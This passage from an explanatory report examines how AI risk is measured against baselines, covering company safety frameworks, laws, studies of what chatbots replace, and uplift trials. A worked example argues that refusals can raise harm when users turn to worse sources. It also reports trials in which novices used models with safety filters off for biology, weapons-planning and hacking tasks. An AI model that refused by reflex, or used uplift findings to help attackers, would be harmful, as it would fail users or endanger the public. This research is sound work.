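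*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) defines a "pre-AI" baseline as one without modern AI systems, such as one limited to the technology of 2023, and a "post-AI" baseline as one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used. They warned that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make every model look safe while the total risk became unacceptable. They recommend that developers state their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it gets too high.

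Even with a fixed baseline, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms and not as percentages.

### What the companies' frameworks say

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures what a model can do against fixed baselines. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For AI research, OpenAI compares its researchers' output with what it was in 2024.

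OpenAI allows the baseline to move when it decides which safeguards to require. If it can confirm that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it may reduce its own. It must first judge that the reduction will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove that it is. OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the higher "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

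Anthropic has changed its position more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) measured the risk of misuse against search engines and textbooks. This baseline could change if society's defences improved or dangerous information spread, but a footnote excluded other companies' language models from it, on the grounds that the fact that those models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy did allow Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. Williams and colleagues report that in October 2024 Anthropic added a broader clause, under which it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

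Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. The version that took effect that July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company declines to commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. A footnote to one threshold still uses a fixed baseline, measuring help in designing new biological or chemical weapons against what the best models of 2023 could offer.

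Anthropic now promises to report the absolute risk of its models even where it thinks they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on this marginal-risk argument to go ahead, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If it relies heavily on the argument, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the August 2026 report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), praised it for covering both absolute and marginal risk.

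Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 made its adoption of some measures depend on whether other developers did the same. Williams and colleagues note that the company dropped this condition in September 2025, but kept a provision for adjusting the security around a model that is no more capable than publicly available ones. In the wording that the Frontier Model Forum quoted in June 2025, the provision applied only if those public models "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September version required only that they have weaker security. The basis for the provision thus changed from evidence that similar models had been harmless to the fact that a thief could get a similar model elsewhere.

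Meta's framework of February 2025 came closest to a pure but-for test. A model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". As with the two fires, if two companies' models could each supply the missing expertise, neither would reach the threshold. Meta's lower thresholds were less strict. According to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), they depended on how much help a model gave, and Meta also weighed the model's benefits.

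Williams and colleagues counted 13 organisations with published frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them referred to rivals' models, explicitly or by implication. Microsoft, for instance, compared its models with tools that included open-weight models, which anyone can download. Amazon compared its own with public research and existing tools such as internet search, a phrase that might include other chatbots. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes developers' baselines as inconsistent.

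### Whether a rival's model should count

Few people object to comparing a new product with some baseline. European transport regulators require a new system to be no more dangerous than existing ones, and Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. Marginal risk is often easier to estimate than absolute risk, because nobody has good data on the probability of a rare catastrophe. Chen and colleagues defend comparing a new system with an existing process on similar grounds, since organisations often cannot find out whether the decisions of either were right.

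The dispute is over whether the baseline should include rivals' models. If a free model already gives out dangerous instructions, a company that spends money withholding the same instructions may protect nobody. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

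Williams and colleagues reply that this argument holds only under several conditions. For deliberate misuse, the person planning harm must know about the dangerous rival and be able to switch to it easily, but they may instead stay with the famous chatbot they already use. The two models must also be no more useful together than either is alone, which Williams and colleagues think unlikely because models have different strengths.

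The argument is weakest for accidental harms, such as bad health advice or encouraging a delusion, because these grow with the number of people exposed. Suppose the invented company's chatbot has a yearly risk of 0.15% per user and a more reckless rival's has a risk of 0.2%. If the company lowers its safeguards to match, its 400,000 users suffer 200 more cases a year. These users were not using the rival's chatbot, so its existence offsets the added cases only to the extent that they would otherwise have moved to it.

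A company also has to know how its rival's model behaves. Williams and colleagues point out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections before it had determined whether the model had definitely passed the relevant threshold. If a developer can't be certain about its own model, it will struggle to assess one it can only test from outside, especially when some safeguards are secret. The developer also has a commercial reason to conclude that its rival's safeguards are worse.

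Even a perfect assessment could start a race to the bottom, in which the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than its rival, but it could keep that promise by being only slightly more protective than the worst company. Its other condition, that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase, is stricter. However, the framework does not specify whether OpenAI measures each increase from a fixed point or from the last adjustment. If it measures from the last adjustment, small increases could add up to a large one.

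The most serious objection is that companies' separate estimates can leave out most of the harm caused by the industry as a whole. Suppose ten companies each run a chatbot like the one in the table, with 400,000 users. Each finds that withdrawing its own product would prevent only 6 cases, because most of its users would move to a rival. The ten estimates add up to 60 cases. Withdrawing all ten chatbots would prevent 600, so the estimates leave out nine-tenths of the harm.

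Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have developed cancer anyway. Some courts would hold every owner liable, although no single owner could have prevented the cancer. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

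Anthropic could fairly answer that it controls only one of the ten chatbots. If withdrawing it would prevent 6 cases, the company could not keep a promise to prevent 60, and by withdrawing it the company might lose whatever influence it has over the other nine. This is a good argument about what one company can achieve, but it does not make 6 cases a fair measure of the company's responsibility, for the reason Parfit gave about people who do harm together. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also warns that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

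Conditional promises are one possible solution. Anthropic has promised to match or exceed its competitors' overall safety if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risks. It has also promised that if it has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay development until it can make that case itself. These promises could raise or lower standards, but Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply.

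GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* expresses concern that other companies will use the 2026 policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, although on balance it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee makes the related point that the policy was never as binding as some readers believed, because it had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

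Shared rules would address the problem more directly, because a regulator can act on all ten chatbots at once. OpenAI proposed a starting point for common safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future* in November 2026. In *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggests that companies define thresholds as an absolute amount of risk above a fixed non-AI baseline, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would have been impossible without AI. Developers could still use marginal comparisons to choose between two models or two safeguards, but a series of small increases would eventually reach the limit.

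### Baselines written into law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts a baseline into law. It requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that is also "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from "a source other than a foundation model", the kind of large general-purpose model that powers a chatbot. A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that its model revealed nothing new.

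This is close to a pre-AI baseline, except that the law has no cut-off date, so information that becomes public after a model's release could still count. If users post instructions from a chatbot on a forum, the forum is arguably a source other than a foundation model, and the same instructions might then fall outside the definition. Courts would also have to decide what "substantially similar" means when the facts are scattered across 40 journal articles and the chatbot assembles them into a plan.

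New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has essentially the same definition and exclusion following amendments in 2026. Neither exclusion would help decide the case of the man with the sedative, because his death is far below both laws' threshold for a catastrophe. Under these laws, it therefore doesn't matter that a web page had the same wrong figure.

European rules are less clear about comparisons with rivals' models. Developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary EU code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Williams and colleagues read the code as allowing a company to compare its model with openly available ones when deciding how well to protect the model from theft. They find it less clear whether the company can use the same comparison to justify weaker safeguards against other harms.

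The AI Act contains a but-for test that applies to ordinary chatbots. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this leads someone to a decision they "would not have otherwise taken" and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The wording closely follows an older EU directive on unfair commercial practices, and the Act does not specify what "otherwise" means.

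Suppose a chatbot pretends to be a doctor and pressures a man into giving up his heart medication. If the baseline is the same chatbot without the pretence, he would have kept taking his pills, and the company has broken the rule. If the baseline is no chatbot, he might have stopped anyway because a forum persuaded him to. The first baseline fits the article better, because the article links the decision to the technique and not to the product as a whole. It also matches the practice of negligence lawyers, who work out what would have happened if only the wrongful part of the defendant's conduct had been corrected.

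Even on that reading, the article's test differs from marginal harm because it requires a change in the person's decision. A chatbot that manipulates someone into one dangerous diet could break the rule even if an honest answer would have left them on an equally dangerous one.

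## What people would use instead

A baseline settles which substitutes are available, but not how many of a chatbot's users would choose each one. Economists who assess mergers have a measure for this. When two supermarkets want to merge, a competition authority asks where the first one's customers would go if it became dearer or worse. The diversion ratio from shop A to shop B is

customers who move from A to B / all customers A loses.

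If shop A loses 100 customers and 30 of them go to shop B, the diversion ratio from A to B is 30%. A diversion share applies the same idea to a chatbot, where the alternatives include asking a sister, asking a doctor and not asking anyone.

The ratio depends on why the customers leave. A small price rise drives away people who have a good alternative nearby, while closing the shop also displaces people who have none. An irritating new warning on a chatbot could therefore send users to different substitutes than a ban would, and a company that studies the few who left over the warning may learn little about where users would go after a ban. Because one conversation may replace six web searches or a single phone call, the ratio can also differ a lot depending on whether it is a share of conversations or a share of time.

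Researchers can estimate diversion shares by asking users what they would use instead, taking the chatbot away, tracking people's browsing before and after they start using it, or studying what happens when a company suddenly widens access.

### Asking users, and removing the product

Asking users what they would have done instead is the cheapest method, and the only one that easily covers those who would have turned to a friend or doctor or kept a worry to themselves. But users have to guess, and experiments on social media suggest how much such guesses can differ from what people actually do.

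*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, recruited before the 2020 American election. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. A little over a quarter of the participants also let the researchers track the apps on their phones.

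People who gave up Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes because about three-quarters of the time went to other apps. Instagram gained 4 minutes, a diversion ratio of 11%, and the rest went in small amounts to Twitter, TikTok, YouTube, web browsers and others. People who gave up Instagram used it for 20 fewer minutes a day and moved nearly all of that time to other apps, though Facebook had no detectable gain. In an earlier experiment that relied on self-reports, participants seemed to have moved much more of their time offline.

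Giving up Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and giving up Instagram improved it by 0.041. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the change is about the same as if 3.8% of people said they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result is weaker evidence, because it was no longer statistically significant once the team adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested. Both figures already account for substitutes, because they compare Facebook or Instagram with whatever people did instead, which was mostly to use other apps.

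The experiment has a limitation that would matter even more for chatbots. Fewer than 1% of the people invited took part, and the team accepted only those willing to leave for $25 a week. Someone who relies on a platform for most of their companionship would probably want more than that, and may have the worst alternatives. Participants also left while their friends stayed, so the results may not show what would happen if everyone left at once. Researchers have since used a similar design with AI chatbots.

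### Searching before and after adoption

Most evidence on what chatbots replace comes from Comscore, an analytics company that records the browsing of American households that agree to install its software. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) used these records in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* to follow 2,041 people who took up a chatbot in the year or so after ChatGPT's release. They dated adoption from the first of three consecutive weeks with at least one visit each, and compared people who had already adopted with people who adopted later.

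Padilla and colleagues report that people who adopted a chatbot searched the web about as much as before for roughly 20 weeks. Their searches then fell by 21.7%, from an average of 33 a week. Searches containing a question word such as "how" or "why" fell by a third. Searches consisting only of a website's name, which people use to reach a site they already have in mind, did not detectably fall.

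*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite. The 4,394 people in the study who started using a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024 searched more around the time they adopted it, and they visited a wider range of websites throughout the following 12 weeks. One explanation is that people take up a chatbot when they have something complicated to find out, such as how to treat a new illness, and so use every source more.

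Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, found that households used search engines more at first after adopting ChatGPT, then less. The study followed 45,386 households from October 2024 to July 2025, of which 1,008 began using ChatGPT regularly during that time and had enough earlier records to study. Before adopting it, these households made about 35 searches a week on Google, Bing and Yahoo. Compared with households that had not yet adopted it, they made about 9 more searches a week in the first four weeks, 6 fewer in weeks 4 to 19, and 14 fewer in weeks 20 to 30, a fall of about 39%. A 12-week study would therefore miss most of the decline.

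Shi, Gu and Zhu do not claim that ChatGPT caused the decline, because households chose when to adopt it. Someone who starts looking for a job may use ChatGPT and Google heavily, then use both less after finding one. That pattern could explain why searches rose and then fell back, but it less easily explains why searches ended up so far below their starting level.

On 5 February 2025, OpenAI let people without an account use ChatGPT Search, which looks up web pages before answering. Households that adopted on or after that date made about 15 fewer searches a week in weeks 4 to 19 after adopting, while earlier adopters searched about as much as before. This suggests that a chatbot replaces search sooner when it can look things up. However, the two groups' searching had already begun to diverge before they adopted, and the researchers call this comparison exploratory.

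### A change in access

The February expansion also allowed a better test, because OpenAI, not the users, chose the date. Shi, Gu and Zhu took 945 households that had already used ChatGPT without an account and compared them with 429 that had used Google's Gemini but never ChatGPT. Over the next 25 weeks, the ChatGPT households had about 0.12 more ChatGPT sessions a week. The estimated change in their conventional searches was zero, with a margin of error of nearly four searches a week in either direction.

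The average does not show the difference between light and heavy searchers. Households that had made fewer than 18.5 searches a week cut them by 3.7, or 35.8%. Those that had searched more had an estimated rise of 2.9, which could easily be due to chance.

The result for light searchers can't be turned into a reliable diversion ratio. Their ChatGPT use rose by only 0.11 sessions a week, which would mean that each extra session replaced 34 searches. Some of this may be due to chance. People may also have asked ChatGPT questions it could now answer during sessions they would have had anyway, which would reduce searches without a matching rise in sessions.

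The two groups had also been searching for different things. Light searchers more often ended up on online tools, such as maths solvers, or on brands' own websites, and less often on social media. Across all the households, visits from search engines to tools fell by about 46% after the expansion and visits to brand sites fell by 27%, while visits to social media did not detectably change. These estimates are fragile and shrink under another statistical method. But it makes sense that a chatbot can replace a calculator more easily than a discussion on Reddit, where people go to hear from other people.

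Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, handled the timing problem differently. They scored 42,886 households by how much of their browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, went to sites whose work a chatbot could do. Households with higher scores were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later. If the score affects later changes in browsing only through ChatGPT, comparing households by score separates the effect of adoption from whatever else was happening in their lives when they adopted. By this method, adoption cut search's share of browsing time by 17.7 percentage points and news's share by 3.9, and greatly increased time spent on leisure sites.

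| Study | Comparison | Change in searching |
|---|---|---|
| Padilla and colleagues | 2,041 adopters in 2022–23, earlier against later | Little change for 20 weeks, then down 21.7% |
| Gholami and colleagues | 4,394 adopters in 2023–24, followed for 12 weeks | A brief rise |
| Shi, Gu and Zhu, adoption | 1,008 adopters in 2024–25, earlier against later | A brief rise, then down 39% by weeks 20–30 |
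| Shi, Gu and Zhu, access | 945 ChatGPT households against 429 Gemini households | No detectable change overall, down 35.8% among light searchers |
| Blank and colleagues | 42,886 households, by their browsing in 2021 | Search's share of browsing time down 17.7 points |

Much of the disagreement comes from how long each study lasted and what it measured. The chatbots also changed, and few of those in the earliest study could look anything up. The studies also used different statistical methods, and Padilla and colleagues warn that the type of model Gholami and colleagues used can give misleading results when people adopt chatbots at different times, because it may use earlier adopters as a comparison group for people who are just starting.

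The result from Blank and colleagues is the hardest to compare with the others because it is a share of time. Taken at face value, their estimates imply that total browsing more than tripled, so search's share could have shrunk even if people searched as much as before. The 17.7-point estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of about 2 to 33 points.

On balance, the studies suggest that regular chatbot users eventually search less, and in particular that they ask search engines fewer questions. None of the studies gives a diversion share. Suppose a household makes 14 fewer searches a week after adopting ChatGPT. Search may have been the alternative for 70% of its ChatGPT questions if it asks 20 a week, but only 20% if it asks 70. Comscore's records show visits to ChatGPT, not the number of questions asked. They also show what people gave up when they started using ChatGPT, which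 may not be what they would go back to if they had to stop.

### What browsing records leave out

All the Comscore results above come from computers, so they miss anything people typed into a phone. This probably matters most for the riskiest conversations, because a person who can't sleep and is worried about a lump or a marriage is more likely to have a phone to hand than a desktop computer.

Browsing records also don't show when a chatbot has replaced a person. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which about a quarter of American users had turned to AI for emotional support. The paper notes that friends and therapists are often asleep or busy when someone needs them, and that people may hold back for fear of being judged or becoming a burden. Without a chatbot, some of these users would have woken a friend and others would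 have waited until morning. Their browsing records would look the same in both cases, because neither involves a website.

Some chatbot use replaces nothing, because people also ask chatbots things they would never have asked a doctor or looked up. In the formula for the chatbot's share of harm, these users count as people who would otherwise use nothing, so any harm the chatbot does them is added harm. A study that measures only which websites lost visits will leave them out and overstate the share of users who would otherwise have used a substitute.

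Blank and colleagues think ChatGPT helps people finish chores faster and that households spend the time saved on leisure, including games. If so, removing the chatbot would change how people spend their time as well as where they take their questions. A student might spend an extra hour on homework and an hour less on a gaming site, and either change could affect the harm an evaluator wants to measure.

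Comscore does not record what people say to a chatbot, so researchers cannot use its data to tell a question about an overdose from a request for a recipe. Gholami and colleagues have a second dataset that includes the conversations, from 308 volunteers who installed a browser extension that saves whole pages. The volunteers were seeking information in two-thirds of those conversations, and they asked for advice in only about 1% of that two-thirds. Researchers would need a far larger sample to learn where people would otherwise have taken dangerous questions.

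### When the people at risk would go elsewhere

Even an exactly correct average diversion share can give a badly wrong estimate of harm. In the invented population, the chatbot adds 80 cases a year if, without it, 50% of its 400,000 users would search, 20% would go to the harmful forum and 30% would use nothing.

Suppose that 20,000 of the users, or 5%, are especially vulnerable and account for 240 of the 600 cases. What this group would do without the chatbot varies from row to row in the table. The other users' choices shift slightly to compensate, so the diversion shares for all 400,000 users stay the same in every row.

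| What the vulnerable 5% would do | Their cases without the chatbot | Other users' cases without it | Cases the chatbot adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as everyone else | 208 | 312 | 80 |
| All use nothing | 160 | 316 | 124 |
| All go to the forum | 320 | 303 | −23 |

A perfect survey of all users would give the same 50%, 20% and 30% whether the chatbot adds 124 cases a year or prevents 23. The effect depends on what one user in 20 would have done without it.

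People differ in what they would use instead of a chatbot. When OpenAI widened access to ChatGPT Search, the average household's searches did not detectably change, but light searchers' searches fell by more than a third. Light searchers may not be at greater risk of harm, but lonely teenagers could differ from other users just as sharply. An evaluator with a limited budget would therefore do better to interview 500 people who had recently been in crisis than to add 500 ordinary users to a general survey.

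### After a refusal

What users do after a refusal needs to be estimated separately from what they do after a company withdraws a chatbot. A withdrawal affects all the chatbot's users and everything they use it for, while a refusal withholds one answer from one person who has already decided to ask. That person might reword the question, try another chatbot, search the web, ask on a forum, or go ahead without an answer.

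Suppose 1,000 people plan to take two drugs together and ask a chatbot about it. If the chatbot answers carefully, 10 of them come to harm. If it refuses, some drop the plan. Half of the rest take the drugs without learning anything more, at a risk of 15 per 1,000, and the other half follow advice from a forum, at a risk of 30 per 1,000. The average risk among those who go ahead is 22.5 per 1,000.

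If 30% of people drop the plan after a refusal, about 16 come to harm, 6 more than if the chatbot had answered. Refusing does better than the careful answer only if at least 56% drop the plan. But if the chatbot's answers were so poor that 25 in every 1,000 people came to harm after reading them, refusing would be safer even if nobody dropped the plan. Whether a refusal helps therefore depends on both how good the answer would have been and where people go next. Scoring every refusal as harmless in a safety test amounts to assuming that everyone drops the plan.

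Nobody has published a study of where people turn after a chatbot refuses a question about drugs, or of whether they come to more harm than people who got an answer. Claims that refusals protect people, or that they drive people to forums, therefore rest largely on guesswork.

The nearest evidence is about switching in general. Gholami and colleagues looked at browsing sessions in which people used both a search engine and a chatbot, and found the moments when someone moved from one to the other and did not go back. In 40% of these, the person left the chatbot for search. Many had probably just finished one task and begun another, so we can't infer what people do after a chatbot refuses them. Researchers could find out with a browser extension that saves both the conversation and the next page a person opens. They would need enough volunteers who ask dangerous questions, and would have to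 decide how to respond when they saw such a question.

### How the substitutes change

Chatbots also change the sources people would otherwise use. Search has changed the most. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, as many as 68% of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to another website. Google's AI summaries appeared on 58% of searches phrased as questions. In March 2025, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of searches with such a summary and on 15% of those without one.

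People who go back to search may still be more likely to see a second opinion than they were with the chatbot. Shi, Gu and Zhu found that people went on to another website from 31.1% of Google searches but only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions. (The comparison is rough, since a ChatGPT session may be about an email or a poem.)

The websites that search results link to are changing too, though not all in the same direction. The Wikimedia Foundation reported that human visits to Wikipedia fell by about 8% in 2025. A study cited in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) found that questions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow fell by a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release.

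Google's AI summaries at first increased activity on Reddit. The summaries can quote most Reddit communities but not sexually explicit ones, which still appear in Google's ordinary results. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds and found that the summaries raised daily comments by 12% in the communities they could quote. The gain was largest where people swap opinions and experiences, apparently because readers of a summary wanted the full discussion. It largely disappeared in those communities after Google launched AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving the search page. Evaluators may therefore find that even the direction of the effect on a forum changes within a year or so.

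People's willingness to turn to one another may also be changing. In an experiment by Shi, Fang and colleagues, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned to discuss personal matters, the preference for taking a personal problem to a human fell by 10.3%, and the preference for taking it to an AI rose by 11.6%. Among those assigned to impersonal topics, neither preference changed much. These are stated preferences, and someone who says they would rather talk to an AI may still ring a friend when something goes wrong. If behaviour follows these preferences, a person's diversion shares will depend partly on how long they have used the chatbot.

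Changes like these can make a chatbot look safer even though nobody is safer. Suppose that good health websites close because their readers have moved to chatbots, and the risk ratio for search in the invented population rises from 1.2 to 1.4. The chatbot's users still have 600 cases, but they would now have 560 without it. Its marginal harm therefore falls from 80 to 40, although it is still 80 when measured against the web before language models.

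## Trials that compare chatbot access with internet access alone

Diversion shares show where a chatbot's users would go without it, and randomised trials can measure the risks of using the chatbot and each substitute. Most of these trials use the internet as the substitute because researchers can give every participant the same internet access but can't standardise help from a relative.

In the usual design, researchers recruit volunteers and let chance decide who may use only ordinary online sources and who may use language models as well. Both groups attempt the same task. The people without models are the internet-only control, and researchers who study dangerous uses of AI call the difference between the groups uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring it as a ratio:

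U = performance with the model / performance without it.

If 15% of people finish a task with the model and 5% finish without it, U is 3. U is a risk ratio, but it counts successes at a dangerous task instead of harms. If nobody in the control group succeeds, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. In a small trial, the control group may have no successes just by chance. If none of 30 people succeed, the true success rate could still be nearly 10%.

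Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the model by itself, to find out whether people contribute anything or simply pass on its answers.

### Two biology trials

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest published trial of whether language models help novices in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted, without being taught how, five tasks that together model the work of recreating a virus. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and 76 to a control group that had only the internet.

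Four people with model access (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so model access may have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, more than doubled it, or had any effect in between. If 6.6% of people succeed without model access, a trial would need over 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

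Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned. It gave a risk ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, a larger share of people with models had made it through than of people with internet access alone. The models most likely helped a little, though the results are also consistent with no help at all.

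*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger effect. The team, from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices written and computer tasks from eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The team had experts' scores for four of the sets, and on three of these the novices with models beat the experts, who had worked without models.

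The blog post by thinkingaides, in *Novice Uplift?*, gives the underlying accuracy as 5% without models and 17% with them. If so, people with models still got about five in six answers wrong. (Dividing 17 by 5 gives 3.4, so the published ratio presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the tasks.)

### Why the two results differ

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since one trial's interval ends almost exactly where the other's begins. The tasks were also very different. A model can answer a written question outright, so the person only has to copy the answer down. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so some participants made the answers worse. In a laboratory, the novice still has to do the work by hand.

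The same gap separates the Active Site result from earlier tests of the models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published reflections on the trial by one of the people who ran it. Before the trial, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The trial's participants may not have known how to use that knowledge. For example, 40% never showed a model a photograph of their work.

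Besides poor lab technique and poor questions, unworkable choices of materials and methods held participants back. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. The task began with a choice of materials that people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several options, including wrong ones, and only 29 people went on to use a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

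The models in the trial often gave bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect if the trial were repeated, but it doesn't show how much larger, because novices may misunderstand good advice too.

The trials also differed in size and in how they assigned people to use a model. Active Site's main result is based on nine completions, while Zhang and colleagues could score many answers from the same person. Ten people did their written tasks, alternating between working with and without models by a fixed rule. This removes differences between individuals from the comparison but makes the result depend heavily on how those ten happened to use the models. The team randomly assigned each of the other 47 participants, who could program, to one condition.

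Both trials tested 2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. METR's post notes that companies released four new frontier models while the Active Site trial was running. That trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so nobody could repeat it for every release. The post suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests run in between. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its scores on standard tests, using a formula fitted to past trials. Few such trials exist so far, and in the Active Site trial, models with high test scores gave participants little measurable help.

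### Later trials

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study by Amazon, in which 527 non-experts used a search engine or an unreleased model to write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which had involved the model. The model made a material difference only to the radiological plans. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the paper's threshold in a repeat test. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the ratings are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

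To count as material, an improvement had to show up both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. For the second comparison, one group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. This comparison is weak because no group spent a second day revising without the model, so some of any improvement could have come from the extra day.

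The research organisation RAND tested how much AI models help people with hacking in a study for the UK AI Security Institute, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Half of the 157 participants had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. The differences in how often the two groups completed a whole attack were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technically trained people. Novices gained most at the beginning, and the team thinks the models helped partly by motivating them to carry on.

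The Institute's own biology work points to larger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The Institute also reported that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That finding is hard to reconcile with Active Site's result unless the models, tasks or amount of support differed.

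### When the harm comes from bad information

Most people who come to harm through a chatbot do so by acting on a false belief, not by trying to build something. To measure this kind of harm, a trial should compare how often people end up with false beliefs when they use a chatbot and when they use the internet alone.

*ChatGPT vs. Google* (Xu, Feng and Chen, 2023), an early example, randomly assigned 95 people to do three tasks with either a chatbot running GPT-3.5 or a copy of Google search. The chatbot users were faster, and the two groups did about equally well overall. But the chatbot users did worse at checking the claims in a news article, because the model often failed to correct a mistake in the question.

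Trials on political knowledge have also found little difference between chatbot access and internet access alone. Tappin describes experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety in which people who used ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, were no better or worse informed than people who searched for themselves. A later British study found the same pattern with more advanced chatbots and a wider range of subjects, including immigration and climate change. If people would otherwise have searched, these results suggest that the chatbots added little or no political misinformation on average.

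In another study Tappin cites, GPT-3.5's fact-checks were worse than human researchers' fact-checks at helping people tell true headlines from false ones. This comparison matters to a newspaper thinking of replacing its fact-checkers, but is less relevant to a reader who would never have looked for a professional fact-check.

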